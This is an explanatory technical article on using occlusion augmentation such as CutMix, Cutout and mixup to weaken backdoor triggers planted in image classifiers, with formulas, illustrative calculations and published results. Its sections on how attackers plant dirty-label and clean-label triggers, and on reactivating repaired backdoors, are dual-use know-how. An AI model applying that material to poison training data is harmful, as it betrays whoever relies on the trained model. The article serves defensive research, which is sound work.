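# Occlusion augmentation as a defence against backdoor triggers in neural networks

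## Backdoor triggers, occlusion augmentation and the defender's two situations

A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, it gives an output that the attacker chose. An image classifier is a network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In such a network, the trigger may be a few pixels in one corner, and the chosen output is usually a single class, the target class.

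Occlusion augmentation is a defence that adds little computation to training. The defender covers or replaces random regions of the training images, which makes it harder for the network to rely on any one small pattern. Computer-vision researchers devised most of these techniques to raise ordinary accuracy. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested one of them, CutMix, against a backdoor. CutMix pastes a piece of one training image into another. The defender has to choose the coverings without knowing what the trigger looks like, so the main question is whether a network that learns to disregard the defender's patches also stops responding to an attacker's patch that looks nothing like them.

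### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Suppose a training set contains 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and an attacker picks "bird" as the target class. The attacker adds a small black-and-white square to the bottom-right corner of 500 pictures of trucks, cats and ships, and labels them all "bird". These pictures have little in common except the square, so the square is the easiest feature for the network to use in predicting their label. The network learns to recognise birds in the usual way, but it also learns to associate the square with "bird". After training, the attacker can add the square to any picture to make the network label it "bird".

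Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built attacks of this kind on handwritten digits and American traffic signs. The traffic-sign triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of that of a network without the backdoor. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A buyer who tests such a model on clean, held-out pictures will find nothing wrong, because none of those pictures contains the trigger.

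A short formula describes how the attacker inserts a patch:

`x' = (1 - m) * x + m * t`

Here x is the original image, t is an image of the same size that holds the trigger pattern, and m is a mask, a grid with a 1 wherever the trigger goes and a 0 elsewhere. The star means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The trigger's pixels replace the original ones where m is 1, and the rest of the image is unchanged. A 3×3 trigger on a 32×32 image covers nine of 1,024 pixels, less than 1% of the picture.

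Published versions of the formula differ in small ways that can confuse readers. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) gives the version used by Neural Cleanse, a method that searches a suspect model for its trigger. In that version, the mask marks the pixels to keep. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) multiplies the pattern by a strength factor and describes a trigger with a small factor as imperceptible. That description is not quite right for a strict 0-or-1 mask, because the original pixels under the mask still disappear and a weak white square comes out dark. A faint trigger needs mask values between 0 and 1. For example, setting m to 0.1 everywhere lays a faint copy of t over the whole picture.

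That example is a global trigger, which covers the entire image. A local trigger, such as the corner square or the Post-it, stays within a small region. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys several global kinds, including low-opacity overlays, artificial reflections and slight geometric warps. A warp moves pixels without mixing anything in, so the mask formula does not describe it, and authors who want to include such cases write T(x) for whatever operation adds the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, instead uses "global trigger" for a trigger of any size that works on images of every class. It calls a whole-image colour change, such as a sepia tone, an "instagram" trigger.

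Attacks also differ in whether they change labels. The bird example is a label-changing, or dirty-label, attack, and its weakness is that a truck labelled "bird" looks wrong to anyone who checks. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that inspecting a few hundred images can expose such an attack. They took a 50,000-image training set in which 100 images carried the trigger and a false label. Using a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted images, they ranked the set by how badly each image fitted its label. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the 100.

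A clean-label attack leaves every label correct, because the attacker adds the patch only to pictures that really do show birds. This hardly works on its own. When Turner and colleagues patched a quarter of the target class, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one choice of target class. The network can already recognise the birds by their ordinary features, so training does little to make it learn the patch. Turner and colleagues therefore altered the pictures first, using either small adversarial perturbations (pixel changes computed to confuse a classifier) or a generative model that shifts each image towards another class. A person still agrees with the label, but the image is harder for the network to classify by its ordinary features, so the network relies more on the patch.

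The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, and it means little without knowing whether it is a share of one class or of the whole training set. If a training set has ten classes of 5,000 images each, an attacker who patches 500 bird images has poisoned 10% of the bird class but 1% of the training set.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe the state of a suspect model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free test images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images, not truly of the target class, that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues write it as a conditional probability:

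`ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target | true label ≠ target ]`

where f is the model.

Suppose the test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 from each of ten classes, and the target class is again "bird". The model labels 9,400 of the clean images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The tester then adds the trigger to the 9,000 images that do not show birds, and the model labels 8,100 of them as birds, so the ASR is 90%.

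The condition on the true label can change the ASR considerably. Abbasi and colleagues define ASR over all test images, including real birds. Suppose a defender repairs the model until it classifies only 90 of the 9,000 triggered non-birds as birds, an ASR of 1%. If the 1,000 real birds are included, and the model correctly recognises 950 of them despite the patch, the ASR becomes 1,040 out of 10,000, or 10.4%, even though most of the counted "successes" are correct classifications. Two papers that use different definitions can therefore report very different figures for equally good repairs.

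Even a perfect repair would probably not bring the ASR to zero. A model that misclassifies 6% of images, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, will label about 0.7% of non-bird images as birds even without a trigger. A low ASR also doesn't show that triggered images get their correct labels, since a patched truck classified as "ship" doesn't count as a success for the attacker. A defence has to lower ASR while keeping clean accuracy high, because a model that labels every image "cat" has an ASR of zero but is useless.

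A high ASR does not prove that someone planted a backdoor, because an adversarial patch, which is computed to fool a model nobody has tampered with, can also push most images into one class. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* points out that searching for the smallest trigger is the same calculation as searching for the smallest adversarial patch. Defenders who run such searches rely on the rule of thumb that planted triggers tend to be smaller than patches that can fool a clean model.

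### Cutout, random erasing, CutMix, mixup and MaxUp

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, with new random alterations each time an image is used. In occlusion augmentation, the defender chooses a mask and a filling and applies the formula above, just as an attacker does to insert a trigger. But the defender moves the mask at random from image to image and leaves the label unchanged.

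Cutout is the simplest case, because the filling is zero:

`x' = (1 - m) * x,   y' = y`

where y is the label. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, blanked one square of fixed size in every image. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, they settled on a 16×16 square, a quarter of the picture. They picked the centre of the square at random and let the square run over the image's edge, which turned out to be critical for accuracy, probably because the network then sees some nearly whole pictures. The size of the region mattered more than its shape. They also advised shifting the pixel values so that they average zero. A blank box in such data has the average colour of the dataset, usually a middling grey, although other authors describe Cutout's box as black.

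Random erasing fills a rectangle in the image with noise. In *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017), each image has a 50% chance of being altered. The rectangle covers between 2% and 40% of the image, varies in proportions and always lies wholly inside the frame. Each pixel in it takes a random value from 0 to 255. The paper also tests filling the rectangle with the average colour, black or white. The label stays the same.

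In CutMix the filling comes from another training image, and the label changes to match:

`x' = (1 - m) * x_A + m * x_B`

`y' = (1 - a) * y_A + a * y_B`

Here a is the share of the picture that the box covers, and each label is a list of class weights that add up to 1. If a box from a cat picture covers a quarter of a dog picture, the new label is 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat. In *CutMix*, Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) drew the share at random between 0 and 1 and copied the box from the same position in the second image. They considered blank and noisy boxes a waste of training pixels and wanted every part of the picture to carry information. Their formula uses the opposite mask, with 1 for the pixels that stay, and λ in it stands for 1 − a.

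Mixup covers nothing and is mainly useful here as a comparison. It averages two whole images and their labels:

`x' = λ * x_A + (1 - λ) * x_B`

`y' = λ * y_A + (1 - λ) * y_B`

*mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) draws the weight λ from a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1. A single parameter, α, controls how strongly the images mix. When α is 1, every weight is equally likely, and when α is near 0, almost every weight is close to 0 or 1, so the images hardly mix. Mixup makes a small patch in one of the two images fainter but does not remove it, and the weight of that image's label falls in proportion.

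*MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2020) chooses among altered copies of an image, so it needs one of the other methods to produce them. It makes several random copies of each image, computes the network's loss (its measure of error) on each, and trains only on the copy with the highest loss. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average over images of `max_i L(x'_i, θ)`, where x'_i is the i-th copy and L is the loss. Ordinary augmentation would minimise the average loss over the copies instead. With four CutMix copies per image, as in the paper's ImageNet experiments, the network evaluates all four but computes the weight updates, which takes more computation, only once. Borgnia and colleagues used MaxUp with four Cutout copies, though against a different kind of poisoning, which makes a model misclassify one chosen image and needs no trigger.

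### Noise patches, content patches and unrelated triggers

The augmentations differ in what they put in the box, so triggers can also be sorted by appearance. A noise patch consists of random pixel values. A content patch has recognisable or regular structure, such as stripes, text, an object or a crop of another photograph. The bomb and flower stickers in *BadNets* are content patches. An unrelated trigger resembles none of the patterns the defender used in augmentation.

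Whether a trigger is unrelated depends on the defender's augmentation as well as the trigger itself. A defender who trained with CutMix has pasted thousands of pieces of real photographs into other photographs, and a flower sticker on a stop sign is fairly similar to that. The same sticker is unrelated for a defender who used only Cutout, whose boxes are flat and grey. A patch of random noise resembles the filling used in random erasing but not the filling used in CutMix. Global triggers are mostly unrelated to all the box methods, since a warp or a sepia tone doesn't look like a box with any filling. A faint overlay is most similar to mixup. Resemblance is a matter of degree, and a plain yellow square lies somewhere between a grey box and a flower. A claim that some augmentation "also stops unrelated triggers" is therefore hard to judge without knowing both the trigger and the filling.

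### Two defenders with different resources

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) divides the defences that work through training into robust training routines, which resist the poison from the start, and methods that correct a model that already has the backdoor. Occlusion augmentation can serve either purpose, but the defender's situation is very different in each case.

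In situation (a), the defender trains a network on data that may contain poisoned examples, perhaps because the images come from the web and there are too many to inspect. The attacker has altered some of the data but controls nothing else. The defender runs the training and can apply augmentation from the first pass, without needing any trusted images. Because the triggered images are in the training set, the defender's random boxes fall on them as well as on the clean ones.

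In situation (b), the defender receives a finished model from a contractor or a public repository and never sees its training data. The attacker may have run the whole training process. Gu and colleagues allow this attacker to choose any training settings and even to write the network's weights by hand. The defender has a repair set, which is a small collection of trusted, correctly labelled images, and uses it to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. Fine-tuning on clean data does not always remove the backdoor by itself. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored American sign classifier on clean Swedish signs, the new model still scored 13 percentage points lower on signs with the trigger than on signs without it.

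The repair set contains no triggered images, which makes it hard to teach the model the right answer when the trigger is present. *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (2022) first reconstructs a likely mask and pattern with Neural Cleanse, assuming that another method has already identified the target class. A defender who uses occlusion augmentation skips the reconstruction and hopes that generic patches will be enough. The repair then works only if its effect carries over to a trigger the defender has never seen. This carry-over matters in situation (a) too, but there the data contains the real trigger.

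Reese and colleagues note that mitigation always reduces clean accuracy, so a defender who treats a model that has no backdoor makes it less accurate for no benefit. Their programme concentrated on finished models because so many organisations obtain their models from third parties.

Most of the evidence on both situations concerns image classifiers, often small ones trained on CIFAR-10. Abbasi and colleagues attribute the field's preference for classification to its central place in computer vision and its ready-made benchmarks. Attacks on other tasks can take different forms. In an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds, a trigger can make the box around one zebra disappear while the rest of the herd keep theirs. The share of images assigned to the target class doesn't measure this kind of damage. Reese and colleagues found that techniques for detecting backdoors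 in one domain, such as image recognition, often failed in another, such as language processing, so success with classifiers is weak evidence that a defence will work on other tasks.

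## Why covering parts of training images weakens a trigger

Covering parts of the training images could weaken a trigger in four ways, which published explanations often don't distinguish. The box may hide the trigger, so the network sees the poisoned picture without it (removal). With CutMix, the trigger may stay visible while the label changes, so it no longer comes with a pure "bird" label (dilution). The defender's own patches appear on correctly labelled pictures of every class, so a patch stops being a clue to any particular class (exposure). Because part of each picture is missing, the network has to classify from what remains visible instead of depending on one small region (reliance on other evidence).

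All four effects can help a defender who trains on a poisoned set. Removal and dilution need triggered images, which a clean repair set doesn't contain, so any benefit from occlusion during a repair with clean images must come from exposure or from reliance on other evidence.

### How often a box hides the trigger

The calculations here and in the next part are illustrations, not experimental results. They use a 32×32 image with a 4×4 trigger in the bottom-right corner, and a defender who applies a 16×16 Cutout box. Rows and columns are numbered from 0 to 31, so the trigger occupies rows and columns 28 to 31. Cutout picks the centre of the box at random from all the pixels. In each direction, the box runs from 8 pixels before the centre to 7 pixels after it, because a box of even width has no middle pixel. The box can hang over the edge of the image.

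To hide the whole trigger, the box has to reach column 31, so its centre must lie in columns 24 to 31. That is 8 columns out of 32, and the same holds for the rows:

`P(trigger fully hidden) = 8/32 * 8/32 = 1/16`

To touch the trigger at all, the box has to reach column 28, which allows centres from 21 to 31:

`P(trigger touched) = 11/32 * 11/32 = 121/1024, or about 12%`

If the centre can fall anywhere instead of on whole pixels, the second figure rises to 14%.

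If an attacker has poisoned 500 images, Cutout hides the trigger completely in about 31 of them on each pass through the data and leaves it untouched in about 441. The box also moves, so a trigger hidden on one pass is usually visible on the next. Turner and colleagues found that about 75 mislabelled images, 0.15% of the training set, were enough to plant a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier. Hiding the trigger in so few images is therefore unlikely to stop an attack.

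A trigger in a corner is also the hardest for the defender to cover. The box covers a pixel in the middle of the picture in a quarter (16/32 × 16/32) of presentations, four times as often as it covers the corner pixel. Since objects tend to sit in the middle, Cutout hides the bird more often than the trigger. Random erasing covers the corner even less often because it keeps the box wholly inside the frame. A 16×16 box then has 17 possible positions in each direction, only one of which reaches the corner, so it hides the whole trigger in 1 of 289 presentations.

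When occlusion covers the trigger, the effect on training depends on the attack. If the attacker changed the labels, the network trains on, for example, a truck labelled "bird" with no trigger to explain the label. In a clean-label attack, it trains on a correctly labelled bird and has to use the bird's own features.

Some theory suggests that such hits can matter more than their frequency implies. *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) analyses a two-layer network whose inputs consist of separate patches. One patch holds a feature of the class, another holds strong noise and the rest hold weak noise. When a feature is rare, ordinary training fits the images that contain it by memorising their strong noise. This makes the loss on those images small, so the network gains little from learning the feature. Cutout produces some copies without the strong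 noise, and the network learns the rare feature from those. A clean-label trigger may behave like the strong noise, but this is only an analogy, because Oh and Yun did not study backdoors and a trigger repeats from image to image while their noise does not.

### What CutMix does to the trigger's label

Borgnia and colleagues drew the mixing weight uniformly in their CutMix experiments and placed the centre of the box uniformly over the image. The calculation here uses the same rules. A box whose area is a fraction a of the image's area has sides 32√a pixels long. For simplicity, the calculation treats the trigger as a point in the corner and ignores clipping, so the label always follows the full size of the box, even when part of the box falls outside the image.

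The box covers the corner when its centre lies within half a side of the corner in both directions:

`P(box covers corner, given a) = (√a / 2) * (√a / 2) = a/4`

Since a averages 1/2, the box covers the corner 1/8 of the time.

Each training image plays two roles in CutMix. As a base it receives a box from another image, and as a donor it supplies one. Suppose the partner image is clean and does not belong to the target class. When the poisoned image is the base, the trigger stays visible if the box misses the corner, and the target label keeps a weight of 1 − a. Averaging over all values of a gives

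`average of (1 - a)(1 - a/4) = 1 - 5/8 + 1/12 = 11/24`

When the poisoned image is the donor, the trigger travels with the box only if the box covers the corner, and the target label then has weight a:

`average of a * (a/4) = 1/12 = 2/24`

The same method gives the cases in which the trigger is out of sight.

| Role of the poisoned image | Trigger visible? | Chance | Average target weight when this happens | Chance × weight |
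|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Yes | 7/8 | 0.52 | 11/24 |
| Base | No | 1/8 | 0.33 | 1/24 |
| Donor | Yes | 1/8 | 0.67 | 2/24 |
| Donor | No | 7/8 | 0.48 | 10/24 |

The two chances of a visible trigger, 7/8 and 1/8, add up to 1. So if every image serves once as base and once as donor, the trigger appears as often as it would without CutMix, because boxes carry as many triggers into other pictures as they cover. But a visible trigger now comes with an average target weight of 11/24 + 2/24 = 13/24, or about 0.54, instead of 1. The remaining 11/24 of the poisoned image's target weight goes to pictures that show no trigger.

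The figure of 0.54 somewhat overstates how much CutMix weakens the trigger. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022), in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, point out that part of a CutMix box can lie outside the image, so the box hides less than its nominal size suggests. If the software recalculates the label from the pixels it actually pasted, the average rises to about 0.65. With ten equally common classes, a tenth of the partner images also come from the target class, birds, which raises the average from 0.54 to 0.59. A defender who applies CutMix to only half the batches gets an average of 0.77.

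Even at 0.54, the trigger is still a strong clue to the label. A network given only the trigger would minimise its loss by predicting the average label, which is 54% bird and about 5% for each of the other nine classes. The attack success rate counts only the top class, which is still "bird", so dilution alone would not defeat the backdoor.

Pictures that carry a share of the target label but no trigger may matter more. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) suggest in *DP-InstaHide* that CutMix works because it often produces patch-free mixtures of the target class, so the model does not depend solely on the patch to recognise that class. This makes sense when the poisoned pictures really show the target class, such as birds. In a label-changing attack, though, the patch-free pieces show parts of trucks and cats partly labelled "bird", and the network can learn nothing useful about birds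 from them.

### Mixup fades the trigger and its label together

Mixup never separates the trigger from the rest of the poisoned picture. If the poisoned image has weight 0.3, the trigger appears at 30% strength and the label is 30% bird. A network can fit all such examples with the simple rule of predicting "bird" in proportion to the trigger's strength. That rule gives 100% bird for a trigger at full strength, which is what the attacker uses at test time.

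No rule of that kind fits the CutMix examples, where a full-strength trigger can come with any target weight between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the picture came from the poisoned image. To predict the label well, the network must also use the rest of the picture. Under mixup, all of a poisoned image's target weight stays in pictures that contain some trace of the trigger, compared with 13/24 of it under CutMix.

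Borgnia and colleagues offer a similar but looser explanation, suggesting that the class can still become associated with the patch under mixup, whereas CutMix may cut the patch apart. This fits their results when the attacker patches every image in a class, where CutMix weakens the backdoor considerably and mixup does not. But in *DP-InstaHide* mixup did help when only a tenth of the class carried the patch. The argument from proportional fading does not explain this result, because it shows only that a network can learn the association under mixup, not how readily it will do so when most birds have no patch. *DP-InstaHide* offers a more general hypothesis, that poisoned examples become less effective when training mixes them with other examples that are mostly unmodified.

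Oh and Yun also conclude that CutMix and mixup work differently. In their model, the benefits of CutMix appear late in training, while an earlier analysis of a similar model traced the benefits of mixup to the early stages.

### Patches that stop predicting a class

Exposure works even if the defender's box never lands near the trigger. Suppose a defender applies random erasing to half of a 50,000-image training set with ten equal classes, and the attacker has put the trigger on 500 images labelled "bird". Each pass then includes about 25,000 noise patches, some 2,500 of them on birds. If the network treats the trigger as another noise patch, about 3,000 of the 25,500 patched images are labelled "bird", or 12%. Chance alone would give 10%, so the presence of a patch is almost useless for predicting the label.

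Noise patches weaken the trigger only if the network cannot tell the two apart. Otherwise, the trigger still predicts "bird" every time, however many noise patches the network is trained on. This is why *Perturb and Recover* (2024) tests striped and text triggers that are unlikely to overlap with defenders' augmentations.

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett measured something close to exposure in networks without backdoors. They covered 30% of each CIFAR-10 test image with patches of other pictures and checked whether the extra wrong predictions were mostly for one class. Their index is high when that class is the same across five separately trained networks. The index was 1.67 with ordinary training, 0.98 with mixup and 0.14 with CutMix. They suspect that the straight edges of a pasted rectangle resemble features of some classes, particularly trucks. So a foreign patch may push an ordinary network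 towards a class even when nobody has planted that association, and CutMix training largely prevents this for patches similar to its own.

When occlusion is used to repair a model that already has a backdoor, it has to overcome an association the model has already learned. In *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) studied backdoors that a model's owner plants to prove ownership later. They reasoned that most such triggers cover part of the image, so they fine-tuned the model on clean images with rectangles of random noise added. They found that this was not enough by itself, and attributed this to the variety of triggers and the model's strong bias towards the poisoned data.

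The most complete exposure would use the attacker's own trigger, which a real defender rarely has. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a repair set of 5% of the clean training data. Retraining with the original trigger cut the attack success rate of a 3×3 checkerboard from 100% to 3.91%. Against a clean-label attack that also used a 3×3 corner grid, the rate fell only from 99.21% to 25.23%, so even retraining with the exact trigger does not guarantee a full repair.

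Li and colleagues also fine-tuned with Cutout, using a 3×3 box, and the checkerboard trigger's success rate fell to 28%, compared with 68% for mixup. The repair set contained no triggers to remove or dilute, so other effects must explain the difference. Cutout's overall contribution is harder to judge because the study has no fine-tuning run without augmentation, and even the standard baseline used random crops, flips and a larger Cutout box. Li and colleagues guess that the black edges left by cropping acted somewhat like the black-and-white trigger, which would have accidentally exposed the model to a similar pattern.

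### Classifying from what remains visible

A network that uses the whole picture should be harder to fool with one small patch. Zhong and colleagues showed that training with random erasing helps a network classify partly covered images. When they covered half of each test image, the error rate was 56% with random erasing and 75% without it.

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett object to this kind of test because a covering removes evidence and may also add misleading evidence. They imagine a classifier that recognises cats by many features, not just their ears, but still fails when the rectangle over the ears has edges typical of a truck. In terms of the four effects, accuracy on covered images does not separate reliance on other evidence from exposure. Their alternative measure compares the gap between training and test accuracy on covered images with the same gap on whole images, which is meant to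 discount the appearance of the covering. CutMix still did best on this measure, scoring 1.09 against 0.57 for mixup and 0.21 for ordinary training.

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*. They took networks without backdoors, found the most influential patch in each training image and pasted it onto 1,000 other pictures. They then counted how many of those pictures the network grouped with the image the patch came from. A version of CutMix for unlabelled data reduced the total influence of such patches by 71% in one network and 45% in another. CutMix does make small regions less influential, though these were natural patches and no attacker had trained the networks to respond to them.

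*Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023) argues that augmentation makes it harder to overfit to features that are "easy to learn but bad", and treats triggers as such features. In their clean-label attack, Turner and colleagues found that a network's loss on poisoned images was low during training, but its loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high throughout, because the network had learned the patch and very little about the birds in the images.

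Making an image's ordinary features harder to use can also strengthen a trigger. Turner and colleagues trained with random flips and small crops, which made a trigger in one corner essentially ineffective. When they put the trigger in all four corners so that it survived the crops, the same augmentation made the attack stronger. They conjecture that the harder task encouraged the network to rely on the backdoor. Cutout might have the same effect because it hides the middle of the image four times as often as the corner, but they did not test it.

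Oh and Yun give the clearest theoretical reason to expect CutMix to avoid this problem. They proved that when their two-layer network minimises the CutMix loss, every patch of a training image contributes equally to the output. A 32×32 image contains 64 tiles of 4×4 pixels, so under the same rule a trigger filling one tile would contribute only 1/64 of the output. Real image classifiers are far deeper than this model, so the fraction is illustrative rather than literal. The theorem also doesn't imply that CutMix makes a network ignore triggers. It shows that the network learns even very rare features and memorises noise, so it would probably learn a trigger too.

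### An experiment that separates the effects

The best evidence on which effects matter comes from another of Tejankar and colleagues' experiments. They trained a network on about 127,000 photographs from 100 classes without using the labels. This kind of training teaches the network to represent altered copies of the same photograph similarly. The attacker had pasted the trigger patch, which covered about 5% of the picture, onto half of the Rottweiler photographs (0.5% of the whole set). The researchers then trained a simple classifier on top of the network with clean, labelled images and added the trigger to 4,950 test pictures of other things.

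Without CutMix, the classifier misclassified 1,412 of these pictures as Rottweilers. With CutMix, it misclassified 268. When the researchers kept the pasted crops but stopped weighting the training target by area, the number fell further, to 104. It was 1,333 when they pasted a black box instead of a crop, and 1,480 when they pasted random noise.

Pasted crops worked better than black boxes because of their picture content, which Tejankar and colleagues believe forces the network to base its decisions on the entire image. A black box hides the trigger just as well and also makes the network work with what remains visible, yet it hardly helped, so neither removal of the trigger nor missing evidence explains the difference. Dilution doesn't explain it either, because the defence worked better without the weighting.

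Another possible explanation is that some of the crops CutMix pastes into other images contain the attacker's trigger. Without the weighting, when a crop with the trigger is pasted onto a picture of a laptop, the training target is still entirely the laptop. The defender therefore unknowingly shows the network the real trigger on images outside the attacker's target class. The attacker in this experiment kept the trigger away from the edges, and in those positions the box rules used above would copy it into another picture between a third and a half of the time. Black boxes and noise never copy the trigger. This experiment does not separate the effect of this exposure from that of greater reliance on the whole picture. It also covers only one target class, in a network trained without labels, so the balance between the two effects could be different in an ordinary classifier.

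### Triggers never learned and triggers suppressed

When a model that already has a backdoor is being repaired, the pasted crops come from clean images, so they cannot contain the real trigger. The model has also already learned to associate the trigger with the target class, and clean images may do little to change that.

The reason lies in how training adjusts a connection between two neurons. Without extra terms such as weight decay, one step changes the connection's weight w by

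`change in w = -η * h * δ`

where η is the step size, h is the activity of the neuron that feeds the connection and δ is the error signal at the other end. Li and colleagues note that clean images activate backdoor neurons weakly or not at all. If h is close to zero, the connection barely changes, no matter how long the fine-tuning lasts. A patch that does activate those neurons gives training something to correct. This would explain why the choice of patch matters so much in a repair, although it is an inference from the formula and not something that Li and colleagues measured for occlusion patches.

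The backdoor can therefore survive in a model that no longer responds to the trigger. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that models repaired with existing methods regained high attack success rates after only a few more epochs (passes through the training data). It also describes reactivating a backdoor using only queries to the repaired model. It is reasonable to infer that the same could happen to models repaired with occlusion, since fine-tuning on covered clean images does not guarantee that the old connections are gone.

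A network that never learned the trigger has no such remnant for an attacker to revive. The attack success rate could be 1% in both cases, but the difference matters to anyone who plans to train the model further on data they haven't checked. Tejankar and colleagues found that training with CutMix from the start could not fully remove the effect of the poisoning, so such a network may still hold a weak version of the backdoor. If the trigger is known, a tester can briefly retrain both the defended model and a model that was never poisoned on a few poisoned images. If the defended model learns the backdoor much faster, it had probably kept part of it.

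## Training on data that may be poisoned

A defender who runs the training can add occlusion with a few lines in the code that loads the images, without guessing the target class or using a second model. The direct evidence that occlusion weakens triggers comes mainly from two papers by one research group and from work on networks trained without labels.

### Setting up the training run

The first decision is which augmentation to use. The results below favour CutMix over mixup for small patch triggers. Cutout is harder to judge. Borgnia and colleagues tested it only against poisoning that needs no trigger. Tejankar and colleagues pasted black boxes into images, which amounts to Cutout, and the backdoor hardly weakened.

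Borgnia and colleagues set the size of the box by the CutMix rules. On a 32-pixel image, half of the boxes are wider than about 23 pixels, while some cover almost nothing. This wide range makes sense when the trigger's size is unknown, but the group did not report trying other sizes against a trigger.

The defender can apply CutMix to every batch or only to some. In the earlier calculation, mixing every batch lowered the trigger's average target weight to 0.54, while mixing half of them lowered it only to 0.77. This favours mixing every batch, but no experiment here has yet confirmed the calculation.

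Training should start from random weights, because a downloaded network may already contain a backdoor. The augmentation should be on from the first epoch, because networks learn triggers early. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a network a second, two-layer path from the image to the classifier. Under five attacks, this simple path had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the main network during the first epochs. They attribute this to poisoned images all sharing one easy pattern, while ordinary classes need more complex features. A defender who turned on CutMix halfway through training would therefore probably be trying to undo an association the network had already learned.

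The last step is to train a second network on the same data with the same settings but no occlusion, and compare the two. The defender can easily measure clean accuracy, but measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, which the defender doesn't have. The practical substitute is for defenders to plant their own trigger in a copy of the data and train both networks again on that copy.

One training run per defence is not enough to judge whether it works. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, trained networks five times with each of several defences. With CBD, a defence based on causal reasoning, the attack success rate of a simple patch trigger averaged 20%, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. Four runs near 1% and one near 96% would give those figures. In that case, a defender who trained only once would most likely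 have concluded that the defence worked.

### A small patch on one class

Work on CutMix as a backdoor defence starts with 2020 experiments by Borgnia and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 after adding 4×4 patches to pictures of one randomly chosen target class, leaving the labels correct. They patched all 5,000 pictures of the class (10% of the training set) in one version and 500 (1%) in the other. They then added the patch to test pictures from one other class and counted how many the network assigned to the target class. This measure is narrower than an attack success rate over all the other classes.

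In *DP-InstaHide*, the 2021 extension, Borgnia and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 runs instead of four, using different pairs of classes. All figures below are percentages.

| Pictures patched | Augmentation | Attack success, 2020 | Clean accuracy, 2020 | Attack success, 2021 | Clean accuracy, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class | None | 100 | 85 | 98.3 | 85.0 |
| Whole class | Mixup | 100 | 85 | 99.8 | 85.3 |
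| Whole class | CutMix | 36 | 94 | 14.1 | 94.2 |
| A tenth of the class | None | 57 | 94 | 45.6 | 94.3 |
| A tenth of the class | Mixup | 42 | 95 | 23.9 | 94.4 |
| A tenth of the class | CutMix | 23 | 95 | 7.0 | 95.1 |

CutMix helped in both versions of the attack, but mixup had no effect when the whole class carried the patch. The 2021 paper also tested spectral signatures and activation clustering, two defences that use the network's internal representations to find and remove suspicious training images. With a tenth of the class patched, the attack still succeeded 48.3% of the time against spectral signatures and 44.0% against activation clustering, and both defences lowered clean accuracy. Neither can be used when the whole class carries the patch, because the class then has no unmodified images.

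These results cover only correctly labelled poison. Neither paper tested CutMix against a label-changing attack like the one in *BadNets*. CutMix could well do worse there, because the patch-free pieces it cuts from poisoned images would give the network no information about the target class.

*DP-InstaHide* includes two harder attacks that leave labels correct, the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues and the hidden-trigger attack. In the hidden-trigger attack, the attacker slightly alters pictures of the target class so that the network represents them much as it represents pictures with the patch. CutMix reduced the success of the clean-label attack from 65% to 15% and of the hidden-trigger attack from 60% to 10%, while mixup reduced them to 25% and 20%. Because the patch never appears in the training data of the hidden-trigger attack, CutMix must stop that attack in some way other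 than covering the patch, perhaps by breaking up the alterations.

These percentages are based on only 20 trials. They are all multiples of 5%, as they would be if each trial was counted as either a success or a failure. If so, the clean-label attack succeeded in three trials against CutMix and five against mixup, a difference too small to rank the two defences. The drop from 13 successes without a defence to three with CutMix is much harder to attribute to chance.

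### Why clean accuracy rose

A nine-point gain in clean accuracy is far more than augmentation usually brings to a network that already works well. Borgnia and colleagues attribute the gain to what the unaugmented network failed to learn. If every bird in the training set carries the patch, the network can recognise birds by the patch alone and learns little about their other features, so it misclassifies birds without the patch at test time.

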